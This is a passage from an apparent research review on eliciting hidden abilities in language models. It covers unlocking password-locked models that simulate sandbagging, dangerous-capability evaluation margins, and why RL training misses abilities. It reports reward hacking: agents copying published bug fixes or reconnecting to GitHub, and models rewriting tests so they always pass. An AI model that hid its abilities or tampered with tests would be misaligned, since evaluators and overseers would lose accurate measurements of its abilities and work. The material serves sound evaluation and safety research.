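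One demonstration of the tested task, written by a version of Claude Opus, fully recovered the hidden performance of both models. For the broadly locked model, a demonstration of a science question also raised the score on the hacking puzzles by 17 points. For the narrowly locked model, demonstrations of other tasks barely changed the puzzle score. This model already did those other tasks about as well as it could, so training on them probably did not change the lock. An evaluator who has demonstrations only for harmless tasks therefore cannot count on them to reveal a dangerous ability.

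The count of "one demonstration" also omits the graded evaluation problems that Taylor and colleagues used to choose a model. They trained on the same demonstration many times and kept the version that scored best on those problems. Choosing the best of several scores tends to exaggerate the gain.

### Graded attempts in place of demonstrations

Greenblatt and colleagues tested expert iteration, a simple form of RL, for cases where nobody can write a good demonstration. In each round, the locked model attempted each of 640 problems once, and the team fine-tuned it on the best 64 attempts. Fifty rounds used 32,000 graded attempts, whereas supervised fine-tuning often needed only one demonstration. RL recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining code faults.

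Training the locked model on its own successes worked only if it sometimes succeeded by itself. At a pass rate of 10%, a round of 640 attempts yields about 64 successes, enough to fill the training set. At 1%, it yields about six, and randomly chosen failures fill the remaining places. At one in 10,000, about 94% of rounds contain no successes to reinforce.

In mathematics, RL recovered much less of the locked model's ability because the weak model it imitated was so poor. RL also failed on models locked to produce random tokens. Fine-tuning the model on a few mediocre demonstrations first often let RL reach high scores sooner. Such demonstrations limit what imitation can achieve, but they can help the model produce its first successes, which RL can then reinforce.

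For programming, the team also tried scoring each answer with GPT-3.5's rating instead of marking it right or wrong. The model being trained learned faster at first, but its programs eventually got worse because GPT-3.5 did not always give the highest scores to correct code.

### Prompts, internal edits and stronger locks

The Elicitation Game, a 2025 benchmark by Hofstätter and colleagues, compared fine-tuning with prompting and with steering the model's internal activity. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), prompting and fine-tuning recovered hidden performance on multiple-choice questions but steering did not, and only fine-tuning worked on code.

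Code is probably harder because the answers are longer. A multiple-choice answer is a single token, so a prompt or an edit has to overcome the lock only once. A program may have hundreds of tokens, which makes it a good demonstration, but the lock can affect every one of them.

Le and colleagues then showed that a different kind of steering can open the multiple-choice locks. Ordinary steering pushes the model's activity by a fixed amount in some direction. Their method instead sets the activity to the position it has when the model is unlocked. Let h be the list of numbers that describes the activity at one layer, and v a direction of length 1 that separates locked from unlocked activity. The edit replaces h with

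h − (hᵀv)v + t\*v.

The middle term removes the current position along v, and the last term inserts t\*, the average position when the password is present.

In one Qwen model, the locked position was −28 and the unlocked position was +68. As the team moved the activity from the locked position towards the unlocked one, accuracy stayed low until about 61% of the way, near +31, and then rose sharply. A common edit that sets the position to zero covers only 29% of the distance, so it recovered little in this model.

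Across eleven locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the new edit recovered 94% to 101% of the gap, compared with 90% to 103% for fine-tuning. Five pairs of recordings, one with the password and one without in each pair, were enough to set up the edit, but a real evaluator would not have the password. In a test without the password, recovery fell to about 28%.

The edit was less reliable for code. It recovered 92% to 105% of the gap in three specialised coding models but only 39% in a general model, whose normal coding also got worse. Le and colleagues built these locks themselves and did not claim that the method would open harder ones.

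Niyigaba and colleagues tested several methods on models released with The Elicitation Game. The table gives accuracy in percent, without the password. "Base" and "instruct" are the two versions of Mistral that The Elicitation Game locked. The circuit-broken models had further training to make the lock harder to open.

| Method | Locked, base | Locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
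|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Supplying the first words of the answer | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Random noise in the weights | 15.6 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Fine-tuning a small addition (LoRA) | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Training selected attention heads | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

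On the ordinary locked models, five examples in the prompt did far better than fine-tuning. This seems to contradict the earlier results, but the fine-tuning may have used too little data. Niyigaba and colleagues used four demonstrations in their main fine-tuning experiments, while Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred for multiple-choice questions. The method in the last row also learns from demonstrations, but it adjusts only certain attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information between tokens. With so few examples, changing less of the model apparently worked better.

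Prompting was also unreliable. Among the models instructed to answer wrongly, five examples in the prompt raised Qwen3-32B's MMLU score from 27% to 73% but lowered Mistral-24B's from 24% to 16%. Taylor and colleagues also tried many prompts, including Bible verses, and found that some of them improved unlocked models as much as locked ones.

Password-locked models are harder to unlock when they are built with circuit-breaking, which trains the model's internal activity, as well as its answers, to differ when the password is missing. Le and colleagues built such a model and found that their edit left it slightly worse than before, while fine-tuning recovered at most 19% of the gap. The ability was still intact, since the model scored within 4 points of its original level when given the password. They think the model redirects its activity each time it runs, which undoes any fixed edit made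 earlier in the network.

Some ways of scoring a recovered ability can also overstate the recovery. When Le and colleagues looked only at which answer letter a circuit-broken model from the benchmark favoured, the edit seemed to recover 89% of the gap. When the model wrote freely, much of its text was incoherent, and the edit recovered 35% of the gap in coherent answers.

### How well do locked models represent natural cases?

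A locked model may be unusually easy to unlock. During locking, it trains on thousands of good answers that follow the password, so training has already reinforced the complete skill, which needs only a different trigger. The sharp threshold that Le and colleagues found suggests that this trigger can work much like a switch. Locked models also give RL a better starting point than models with naturally hidden abilities might, because the weak answers they imitate come from a model that was trained on good answers.

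Greenblatt and colleagues tested part of this concern with very small models that applied sequences of simple functions to four numbers. Some models learned the task first and acquired the lock later through fine-tuning, while others were trained with the lock from the start. The models locked from the start needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock, though still only a small number. This suggests that adding the lock late makes recovery easier, but not by an enormous factor, at least on a toy task.

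Other comparisons suggest the opposite. Unlike natural failures, the circuit-broken models were designed to resist correction. Song and colleagues' coding model, which had repaired some bugs without submitting its work, needed only a new submission rule and no demonstrations. Taylor and colleagues found that one demonstration raised an unlocked model's score on difficult science questions by 10 points. On the hacking puzzles, a demonstration raised the narrowly locked model's score by about 35 points, while the password raised it by only 13. Some of the gain from the demonstration must therefore have come from something other than removing the lock, such as useful techniques it contained.

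The main doubt concerns tasks for which pretraining may have taught a model the relevant facts and each step, but no prompt makes the model combine them. Under Greenblatt and colleagues' definition, such a model lacks the ability, so experiments with passwords cannot show how much data it would need. Greenblatt and colleagues also expect their results to be less informative about accidental failures than about deliberate hiding, since good answers may be less prominent in an ordinary model. One demonstration is therefore closer to a minimum than to a typical requirement, though it is a realistic estimate when the model already has the whole skill and only has to learn when to use it.

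### Testing for dangerous abilities

Developers and governments use tests of dangerous abilities to decide which safeguards a model needs. A test score is only a lower bound on what the model can do, so evaluators try to bring out as much of its ability as they can and then add a safety margin for what they missed.

UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists common ways to bring out a model's abilities. Evaluators can write prompts that divide a task into steps, provide a command line or internet access, choose the best of several answers, or have several copies of a model criticise each other. AISI cites research in which such methods improved performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training computation would have. The protocol also calls for a proper baseline, a pilot study and a record of failed attempts, because methods that work for one model or task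 often do not work for another.

Evaluators must also decide which failures to count. METR (2024) recommends that evaluators overlook failures that are easy to fix, such as a refusal or a software bug that cuts off the instructions. They can fix the problem and rerun the task, or count the task as a success. If the model reasons wrongly about a difficult concept, they should try to correct this on practice tasks but count any such failures that remain on the final test. Some fixes help on one task and hurt on another, as when a model checks its work so carefully that it runs out of time. In these cases, evaluators can either make the fix on the final test or develop a general remedy on the practice tasks and accept the failures that remain.

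Afterwards, the evaluators state that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically and that their safety margin is large enough. METR suggests that another team try to beat the score and that evaluators test their procedure on a password-locked model. It described the guidelines as informed guesses and had not yet applied them in a full evaluation.

A margin means acting before the measured score reaches the danger level. Suppose a developer has promised stronger safeguards once a model can do 50% of a set of dangerous tasks. If the developer expects later improvements to raise the score by as much as 15 points, it should introduce the safeguards at a measured score of 35%.

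METR (2024) tried to estimate how large such improvements are by giving 195 computer and reasoning tasks to successive versions of GPT-4. Using the same simple software, the base model succeeded on 5% of the tasks and the version OpenAI released in June 2023 succeeded on 30%. METR then added better tools and a second model that chose the best of eight possible actions at each step. This raised the score to 38%, an increase small enough to be due to chance.

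The right margin therefore depends on how much post-training a model has already had. A base model needs a very large margin, and METR's results suggested that a competently trained model needs a smaller one. However, METR had tried only some of the available methods and still expected considerable room for improvement. It had also spent just a day or two on prompts for the base model, so its results may overstate the gap between the base model and the trained one. The models dated from 2023, and newer ones can make better use of long attempts.

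UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that, on hacking tasks, models released since November 2025 can productively use 10 to 50 times more tokens than typical tests allow. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only after AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt. Each doubling of the limit added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. An attempt at the highest limit cost about $10 on average, so the expense comes mainly from running many tasks several times. AISI cautions that the pattern may not hold for other kinds of tasks and notes that METR's results suggest it does not hold for all software engineering.

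Who can use the model matters as much as the budget. The locked-model results suggest that if outsiders can fine-tune a model, evaluators should assume those outsiders can recover a complete but hidden skill with very few good demonstrations. No single test can establish what outsiders could elicit from a model whose weights are public, since better training methods and tools may appear later. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* observes that a developer probably cannot replicate in advance what the whole research community will do with such a model. It recommends that developers forecast improvements in elicitation and monitor them after release.

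## Why does training miss abilities that the model has?

Post-training can miss an ability for four main reasons: no training task calls for it, the model succeeds too rarely for RL to reinforce it, the grader rewards the wrong thing, or the demonstrations are worse than what the model can already do. The password experiments mostly avoided these problems because the researchers knew which ability to look for and had good demonstrations and reliable graders. Developers of ordinary models often have none of these advantages.

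### No task calls for the ability

Training strengthens what a model does on its training tasks. If none of those tasks requires an ability, the model is never rewarded for using it and never sees it demonstrated. Even a small difference between the training tasks and how the model is used can leave an ability untrained.

A coding model works through a harness, the software that connects it to its tools, and each harness expects commands in its own format. The Qwen Team (2026), in the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report*, tested ten models with five harnesses. GLM-4.7 wrote correctly formatted commands every time in one harness, 95% and 91% of the time in two others, 64% in a fourth and never in the fifth. Its predecessor, GLM-4.6, did so 24% of the time in the fifth. GLM-4.7's perfect score in one harness means that it can call tools, so its training probably lacked the fifth harness's format,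 though the test does not show what that training contained.

The Qwen Team also trained its own model on more and more formats while keeping the amount of data the same. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose with the number of formats, so the gain came from the added variety.

Training can improve a model's performance on cases it does not cover. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes RL with four simple harnesses. The model's average score on a software benchmark rose from about 50% to 66% on three well-known harnesses that were not used in training. Some of that rise may be general improvement at programming, as there was no comparison run with a single harness to rule this out.

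### The model almost never succeeds

GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, compares rollouts on the same task, much as Song and colleagues' bug-fixing scheme did, but also takes account of how widely their rewards vary. The model makes a group of G attempts, which earn rewards r₁ to r_G. The advantage of attempt i, in the form given by Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, is

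Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (σ + ε).

Here r̄ is the group's mean reward, σ is its standard deviation, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

Suppose a success earns 1, a failure earns 0, and one of eight attempts succeeds. The mean is 1/8 = 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875) ≈ 0.331. The success gets an advantage of 0.875/0.331, or about +2.65, and each failure gets −0.125/0.331, or about −0.38. The update therefore moves the model strongly towards the success and slightly away from each failure.

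If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean of 0, so every advantage is 0 and the eight rollouts don't change the model. Dividing by the standard deviation gives a rare success extra weight (a single success among 64 attempts gets an advantage of about +7.9), but it doesn't help when every attempt fails.

*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of RL training, describes a run in which the reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps. The task was far beyond the model, so every attempt failed and there was nothing to reinforce.

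Groups can also fail for reasons that have little to do with ability. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) examines one group of eight failed attempts. Four reached the limit of 8,192 tokens without running any code, and a fifth was cut off after one failed call. Only the other three settled on a wrong method. In a simpler case from Verma, a limit of 256 tokens cut off every rollout on an arithmetic puzzle before it reached an answer. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the reward rose to 2.96 out of about 3.

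Whether a group is useful depends on the pass rate p. A group of G independent attempts contains both successes and failures with probability 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

| Pass rate | Groups of 8 with a signal | Groups of 64 with a signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6% |
| 1% | 8% | 47% |
| 2% | 15% | 73% |
| 3% | 22% | 86% |
| 20% | 83% | Nearly 100% |
| 50% | 99% | Nearly 100% |
| 70% | 94% | Nearly 100% |
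| 95% | 34% | 96% |

These figures explain why people who build training tasks look for a minimum pass rate. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted 2% to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. At 2%, a batch of 64 rollouts contains a success about 73% of the time. At 0.1%, it does so only 6% of the time, so 94 batches in 100 are wasted. A task with a pass rate of zero may also be impossible. One founder would accept such a task only if a second person had solved it without seeing the answer.

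One interviewee suggested dropping a task once its pass rate reaches about 70%. At that rate, 94% of groups of eight rollouts still contain both successes and failures, so the task still provides a training signal. The more likely reason to drop it is that the model has less left to learn from it and would benefit more from the same number of rollouts on a harder task. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) describes an automatic system with similar limits. After a few trial rollouts, the system skips problems with a success rate above 75% and postpones those below 12.5%.

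The best pass rate is probably near 50%. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) points out that a group with k successes among N attempts allows k(N − k) comparisons between a success and a failure. With eight attempts, that is 16 comparisons when four succeed but only 7 when one does. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (Beliaev, 2026) accepts 50% as a default but notes that such arguments are not proofs and that errors in the reward can shift the best value.

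The loss directly affects latent abilities. If a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, it has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256), but eight training rollouts will all fail about 92% of the time. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) makes the same point about its own groups of eight and names larger groups as one direct remedy, though going from 8 to 64 rollouts multiplies the compute for every task by eight.

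It is less clear how much these dead groups hurt a model overall. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a strong negative correlation (−0.86) between the share of problems with no correct rollout and the model's performance. But a weaker model fails more problems anyway, so the correlation does not show that the lost signal caused the poor performance. Verma nearly stopped a run on hard competition mathematics because 70% of its steps showed zero reward, then found that the model was learning steadily from the other steps. A model can improve despite many dead groups, but they waste computation, and it cannot learn directly from the problems that produce them.

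### Long tasks multiply the failures

A model can be fairly good at every step of a task and still almost never complete it. If a task has ten steps and the model gets each one right 60% of the time, it completes all ten with probability 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. A group of eight rollouts would then contain a success less than 5% of the time. If the grader checks only the final result, all eight rollouts will usually score zero, just as they would for a model that can't do any of the steps.

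To reach a pass rate of 2%, a model must get each step right 68% of the time in a ten-step task, 92% in a 50-step task and 97% in a 130-step task. Tasks this long are now normal. Qwen3-Coder-Next's average number of turns per software task grew from 50 to 130 during RL.

The multiplication assumes that the steps are independent and that all of them have to succeed. Real agents can notice and fix mistakes, so many of those 130 turns are corrections, and long tasks often go better than the formula predicts. They can also go worse, when an early mistake spoils the later steps.

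In training records, failures do build up over the turns of an attempt. *RTPO* (2026) trained a model on airline customer service. Only 6.88% of the main attempts failed in the first turn, but 40% eventually succeeded, and most errors came in the middle or later. At a constant risk of 6.88% per turn, the success rate would fall to 40% after 13 turns.

In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) produced the problem under controlled conditions. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to find the path from the centre of a star-shaped network to a given endpoint. With three branches of three points each, the model initially succeeded about 20% of the time, and ordinary RL raised that rate. With ten branches of ten points each, no rollout succeeded at any time in training, and the model learned nothing. The same rule solves both puzzles, but the larger network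 has more branches as well as longer ones, so length was not the only difficulty.

Length also makes the remaining training signal less precise. GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. If the model takes nine good steps and then makes a fatal mistake, the update makes all ten steps less likely. Over many rollouts, the penalty on the good steps tends to cancel out because they also appear in successful rollouts, but this can only happen if some rollouts succeed.

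### The grader rejects good work or rewards a shortcut

A grader can hide a model's successes by rejecting correct answers. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) compared a reward for correct answers with one that also required the answer to appear in a particular LaTeX box. Base models often didn't use the box at first, so the stricter reward penalized many correct solutions. Training then focused on the format, and the model failed to learn how to solve the problems. Such errors matter most for rare abilities. If a model succeeds 2% of the time and the grader rejects half of the successes, the measured pass rate is 1%, and the chance of at least one rewarded success in 64 rollouts falls from 73% to 47%.

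A grader can also be too coarse. Software tests give every passing repair the same score, so RL doesn't favour elegant repairs over clumsy ones, even if the model can write both. *MiMo-V2.6* reports that models trained only to pass tests increasingly hid errors instead of handling them, loosened checks on input and added code for situations that might never arise. When another model compared the passing repairs and gave more credit to the better ones, the trained model tended to write smaller, more precise changes.

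The most damaging graders reward a shortcut. *MiMo-V2.6* documents several cases in which agents had to repair a bug in an older version of a public program. In one, the agent had to fix a fault that broke imports on Windows in pytest, a Python testing tool. It installed a newer release, in which the developers had already fixed the fault, and read the source code. Other agents downloaded repaired files from GitHub or looked up the original fix in the project's bug tracker. The copied repair passes every test, so it earns full reward.

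This is reward hacking. The task was meant to strengthen the model's skill at tracing a fault through unfamiliar code, but the update strengthens its habit of searching for a published answer, which is useless on a bug that nobody has fixed yet. The reward still rises steadily, so a developer who looks only at the reward will miss the problem.

Closing such leaks is slow. The MiMo developers deleted leftover files that revealed the answer, cut off network access and had an agent attack the training environments until it found no more exploits. They also gave confirmed cheating zero reward. Confirmed cases then stayed below 2% of attempts, not counting any cheating the auditors missed. The Qwen Team had removed each project's later history from its environments, but as RL went on, the agent learned to reconnect the project to GitHub or download a fresh copy. The team then blocked any command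 that combined a repository address with a download tool, and found by inspection that the cheating had effectively stopped.

In these cases nobody could measure exactly how much real skill the cheating displaced. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a small task where this can be measured. The model must combine given numbers to reach a target, and it may edit both its solution file and the test file. It can earn the reward by solving the problem or by rewriting the test so that it always passes. The researchers check the arithmetic separately and don't use that result in training.

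Six of the eight models that went straight into RL did not learn to cheat and got better at the real task. The researchers then fine-tuned the resistant models on about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini before running RL. About 1.2% of these solutions cheated but remained in the data because the filter kept every solution that passed the test, including those that had tampered with it. During RL, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then learned to cheat on 96% of problems, always by disabling the test, while Llama 3.1 8B still did not learn to cheat. In models that learned to cheat, the true success rate stalled or fell while the reward rose.

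The GRPO formula helps explain why cheating displaces the real skill. On a problem that the model cannot yet solve honestly, a single cheating attempt among eight gets the full advantage of +2.65. Training therefore reinforces cheating most strongly on the hard problems, which are meant to draw out rare abilities. Once nearly all attempts cheat, all eight attempts pass in nearly every group. Every advantage in those groups is zero, so the test reward no longer moves the model back towards honest solutions.

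A grader built from another model can reward irrelevant features of an answer. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) describes how OpenAI trained a grader to favour a "nerdy" personality. The grader gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, and several versions of ChatGPT learned to mention them.

### The demonstrations are worse than the model's own work

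Supervised fine-tuning makes the demonstrated answer more likely and other answers less likely, including better ones the model could have given. The training objective doesn't measure quality, so training moves the model towards the demonstrator's level whether the model is more or less capable than the demonstrator. Greenblatt and colleagues saw this when they trained password-locked models on demonstrations from a weaker model, and the locked models remained well short of their hidden ability.

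*From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) tested the effect on ordinary models by fine-tuning two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3-8B and Tülu3-8B, on answers from a model half their size. Their scores fell on almost every task. Their average scores rose when the same source data was arranged in pairs of a better and a worse answer, and the models were trained to prefer the better one. A strong model can learn from the difference between two answers how to write one better than both. The weaker model's data was therefore useful, but training the stronger models to imitate it limited them to the weaker model's level.

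Demonstrations from a stronger model can also make a model worse. In *Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models* (2026), a Qwen model learned from a stronger expert's successful attempts, mixed with its own. Its average success rate across seven kinds of office and computer tasks fell from 78.0% to 63.1%, with drops ranging from 4 points on detecting anomalies to 30 on auditing payrolls. Both models used the same harness, which developers had already refined, and the paper attributes the failure to how imitation interacted with that harness. A demonstrator's score is therefore not enough to predict whether its demonstrations will help, because the learner also has to be able to make the demonstrated approach work.

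Weak demonstrations may do less damage when the model does not have to copy them to the end. *Blending Supervised and Reinforcement Fine-Tuning with Prefix Sampling* (2025) used only the beginning of each demonstration and let the model finish the solution under RL. Demonstrations from a model with 1.5 billion parameters worked almost as well as those from one with 32 billion. But the model being trained also had 1.5 billion parameters, and the smaller demonstration model had already learned from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. The experiment therefore does not show that the method works when the demonstrations come from a model worse than the one being trained.

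The ceiling comes from the demonstrations, not from supervised fine-tuning itself. Li and Liu warn that researchers who compare RL with fine-tuning on weak examples may therefore mistake an effect of the data for an effect of the training method.

### Remedies

Developers have four common remedies: easier versions of a task, hints, partial credit, and a few demonstrations before RL. All four mainly help when the model rarely or never succeeds at the task. They don't help when no task calls for the ability or when the grader rewards shortcuts. Developers need to create new tasks to fix the first problem, and to improve the grader and close leaks to fix the second.

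On easier versions of a task, the model again succeeds at some attempts and fails at others. Verma's model, which had stalled, started to learn once training began with easier tasks. Prakash and Buvanesh got their model to solve the large network by mixing networks with five branches of five points into its training, although some other easy networks did not help.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Envs-FORGE*, automated the choice of task difficulty. Their system estimates a model's pass rate on each task and has another model write a harder, easier or different version, aiming for a pass rate of 50%. Training on 100 such tasks raised a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on a test of command-line work from 40.0% to 49.2%. The best method that ignored the pass rate reached 46.8%, so most of the gain came from having new tasks and less from adjusting their difficulty.

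Hints keep the task the same but give the model part of the solution. They are especially effective when solutions are long. In the ten-step example, a model that receives the first six steps has four left, and its chance of success rises from 0.6% to 0.6^4, or 13%. Beliaev's system adjusts the length of the hint during training so that about half of all attempts succeed, then withdraws the hints over roughly the last fifth of the run. With equal training computation, a 0.6-billion-parameter model solved 2.1 times as many new problems as one trained with plain GRPO, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model solved 1.6 times as many. The comparison leaves out the computation initially used to measure how hard the problems are. The method also requires a correct solution to every problem. These solutions came from DeepSeek-R1, so some of the improvement may reflect new knowledge rather than latent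 ability.

Partial credit gives failed attempts different scores, for example by the number of tests they pass. This also helps when a grader is too coarse. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which removes the size of the difference between scores. Suppose seven of eight failed attempts score 0.2 and one scores 0.6. Their advantages are −0.38 and +2.65, the same as if the best attempt had solved the task. This helps a lot when the higher score reflects real progress, but the model learns just as strongly from a trick or an accident. Verma warns that a reward with more possible values offers more ways to game it.

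Partial credit also has to be based on something other than eventual success. Prakash and Buvanesh tried a method that scores each step by how much it raises the chance of finishing correctly, but no continuation finished correctly, so every step scored zero. Tests alone give all passing answers the same score, so *MiMo-V2.6* multiplies the test result by scores for the quality of the code and of the agent's working method. A failed attempt still gets zero, so the extra scores can rank successes without giving credit to failures.

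A few demonstrations before RL can supply the first successes. Cai and colleagues had a teacher model write solutions to about 20 problems at the edge of what each model could solve, fine-tuned the model on them, and then used RL, for three rounds in all. Across five models, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, while RL alone lowered it by 0.5. The procedure also chose the difficulty of the RL problems, so the gain cannot be attributed to the demonstrations alone. For Qwen3-8B, plain RL did better on two of the three tests.

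How much a model gains from demonstrations also depends on its earlier training. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), fine-tuning a Llama base model with 3 billion parameters on worked reasoning before RL brought only modest gains. The gains were much larger when the model had additional pretraining before the fine-tuning.

RL after the demonstrations can also raise a model above the demonstrator's level, because the grader rewards any attempt that works, whether or not it resembles the examples. But the demonstrations influence which attempts the model makes. In Khalifa and colleagues' experiment, fewer than 200 cheating examples among 15,600 were enough to steer the RL that followed.

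## Can training on rewards create an ability the model lacked?

Reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at problems it could already solve now and then. In some experiments it has also let models solve problems they had failed hundreds of times, usually by combining skills they already had. Researchers disagree about whether this counts as a new ability, partly because they allow the original model different numbers of attempts. If every attempt at every training task fails, the model learns nothing from the rewards and needs demonstrations or other outside help.

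### The base model catches up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RL by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Its mathematics experiments mainly used Qwen2.5 base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and versions of them that other teams had trained with rewards for correct final answers.

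The RL models solved more problems than their base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a test with many physics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model's solve rate was about 9 percentage points higher than its RL version's at 128 attempts per problem. Two stronger RL models led their base models by nearly 30 points with one attempt but were still overtaken when the number of attempts increased.

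A model can improve on average and still solve fewer problems. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems in 5% of attempts. After RL, it solves six of them 90% of the time and the other four never. Its pass@1 rises from 5% to 54%, but its pass@128 falls from 99.9% to 60%. Yue and colleagues saw this pattern after RL, with more problems at success rates near 100% and more at zero.

They concluded that RL "sharpens" a model, making solutions it can already produce more frequent without adding new ones. On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, almost every problem that the RL model solved was one that the base model had also solved. The base model also found the RL model's solutions unsurprising. Yue and colleagues measured this by perplexity,

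perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)),

where x is the problem and y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the solution. A low value means that the model assigns the tokens high probabilities on average. The RL model's solutions fell in the lower part of the range for the base model's own solutions. This check covered only two problems, with 16 solutions from each model, so it supports the conclusion only weakly.

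The result was similar across six RL algorithms. In one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. A loss of variety explains only part of the result. When the team made the RL model's sampling as random as the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

Distillation had a different effect. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B learned from solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, and its whole pass@k curve was well above that of its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. A teacher's solution can contain steps that the student would almost never generate, whereas a reward only indicates which of the student's own attempts worked.

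Later work found the same pattern. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school problems on which a small Qwen model's most likely answer was wrong before RL and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. It had succeeded in 23.5% of single attempts, so these problems were not especially hard for it. In November 2026, Verma reported that RL raised the pass@1 of Qwen3-14B by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. On a test of 30 problems, that drop would be one problem. Power sampling also fits the sharpening account, because it achieves much of the same improvement without training.

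### Why a reward mostly changes the odds

Many RL methods include a penalty for moving too far from the original model. They maximise the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how much the new probabilities differ from the old ones. Li and Liu use the known solution to this problem to explain sharpening. If the original model gives answer y the probability p₀(y), and the answer earns reward R(y), the best new probability is

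q(y) = p₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. For two answers a and b, this means

q(a)/q(b) = [p₀(a)/p₀(b)] · exp([R(a) − R(b)]/β).

The reward multiplies the original odds by a fixed factor. If β = 0.1 and a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong answer 0, the factor is e^10, or about 22,000. A right answer with probability 0.001 starts out 500 times less likely than a wrong answer with probability 0.5, and after training it is 44 times more likely. A right answer with a probability of one in a billion starts out 500 million times less likely than the same wrong answer, and is still about 23,000 times less likely after training. The two answers end up equally likely if the right one starts with a probability of about one in 44,000.

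Sharpening can produce a sudden jump in a score, because a rare answer can become the usual one as soon as its reward outweighs its low starting probability.

A smaller β weakens the penalty and raises the factor. At β = 0.05, the factor is about 485 million, which almost makes up for odds of one in a billion. But the formula describes the ideal result of training. In a real run, the model has to produce the right answer before training can reward it, and an answer with a probability of one in a billion will almost certainly not appear in a few million attempts.

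The penalty cannot be the whole explanation either. Yue and colleagues left it out of their own training runs, and the base model still overtook the RL models. When they added a weak penalty, pass@1 stayed about the same and pass@128 was much lower. The more basic limit is probably that the model must sample a success before training can reinforce it.

Li and Liu distinguish four regimes by how easily the model can produce the desired behaviour before training.

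| Regime | Before training | What training needs |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration-covered elicitation | The model produces the behaviour readily | Examples or rewards that make it consistent |
| Tail reweighting | The behaviour is rare but appears in a large sample | A grader that picks out the rare successes |
| Barrier-crossing discovery | Success depends on a series of unlikely intermediate steps | Search, rewards for good steps, tools or interaction |
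| Unsupported | The model cannot produce the behaviour | New information, such as more data or stronger pretraining |

In the first two regimes, training brings out an existing ability. In the third, RL can help create one, but Li and Liu attribute the new ability to the whole system. A search program may keep a promising partial solution that ordinary sampling would have discarded, and the reward then makes the successful route more common.

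The boundaries are less clear than the table suggests. Li and Liu define unsupported behaviour as having zero probability, but a language model gives every text some probability, so in practice unsupported behaviour is behaviour too rare ever to find. The line between rare behaviour and behaviour behind a barrier also depends on how many attempts the budget allows. If a solution needs four steps that each succeed 5% of the time, a full solution appears about once in 160,000 attempts, which is rare with a large budget but out of reach with a small one.

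### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Under pass@k, a problem counts as solved if any of k attempts gives the right answer, even by luck, and luck matters more as k grows. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have about a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore proposed CoT-Pass@K in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. CoT-Pass@K is calculated like pass@k, except that an attempt counts only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct.

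Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, an RL-trained version of it. A smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, checked each solution several times. The base model again caught up by ordinary pass@k, but the RL model kept a clear lead by the stricter measure on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The lead was especially large on the 2025 problems, which the base model could not have memorised because they appeared after its training data ended.

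The other benchmarks gave less support. On MATH-500 and AMC23, the base model also found sound solutions quickly. On Minerva, where Yue and colleagues had found the 9-point gap, RL brought no improvement even by the stricter measure. Wen and colleagues suggest that the RL data did not suit this test, because the data contained only math problems with whole-number answers.

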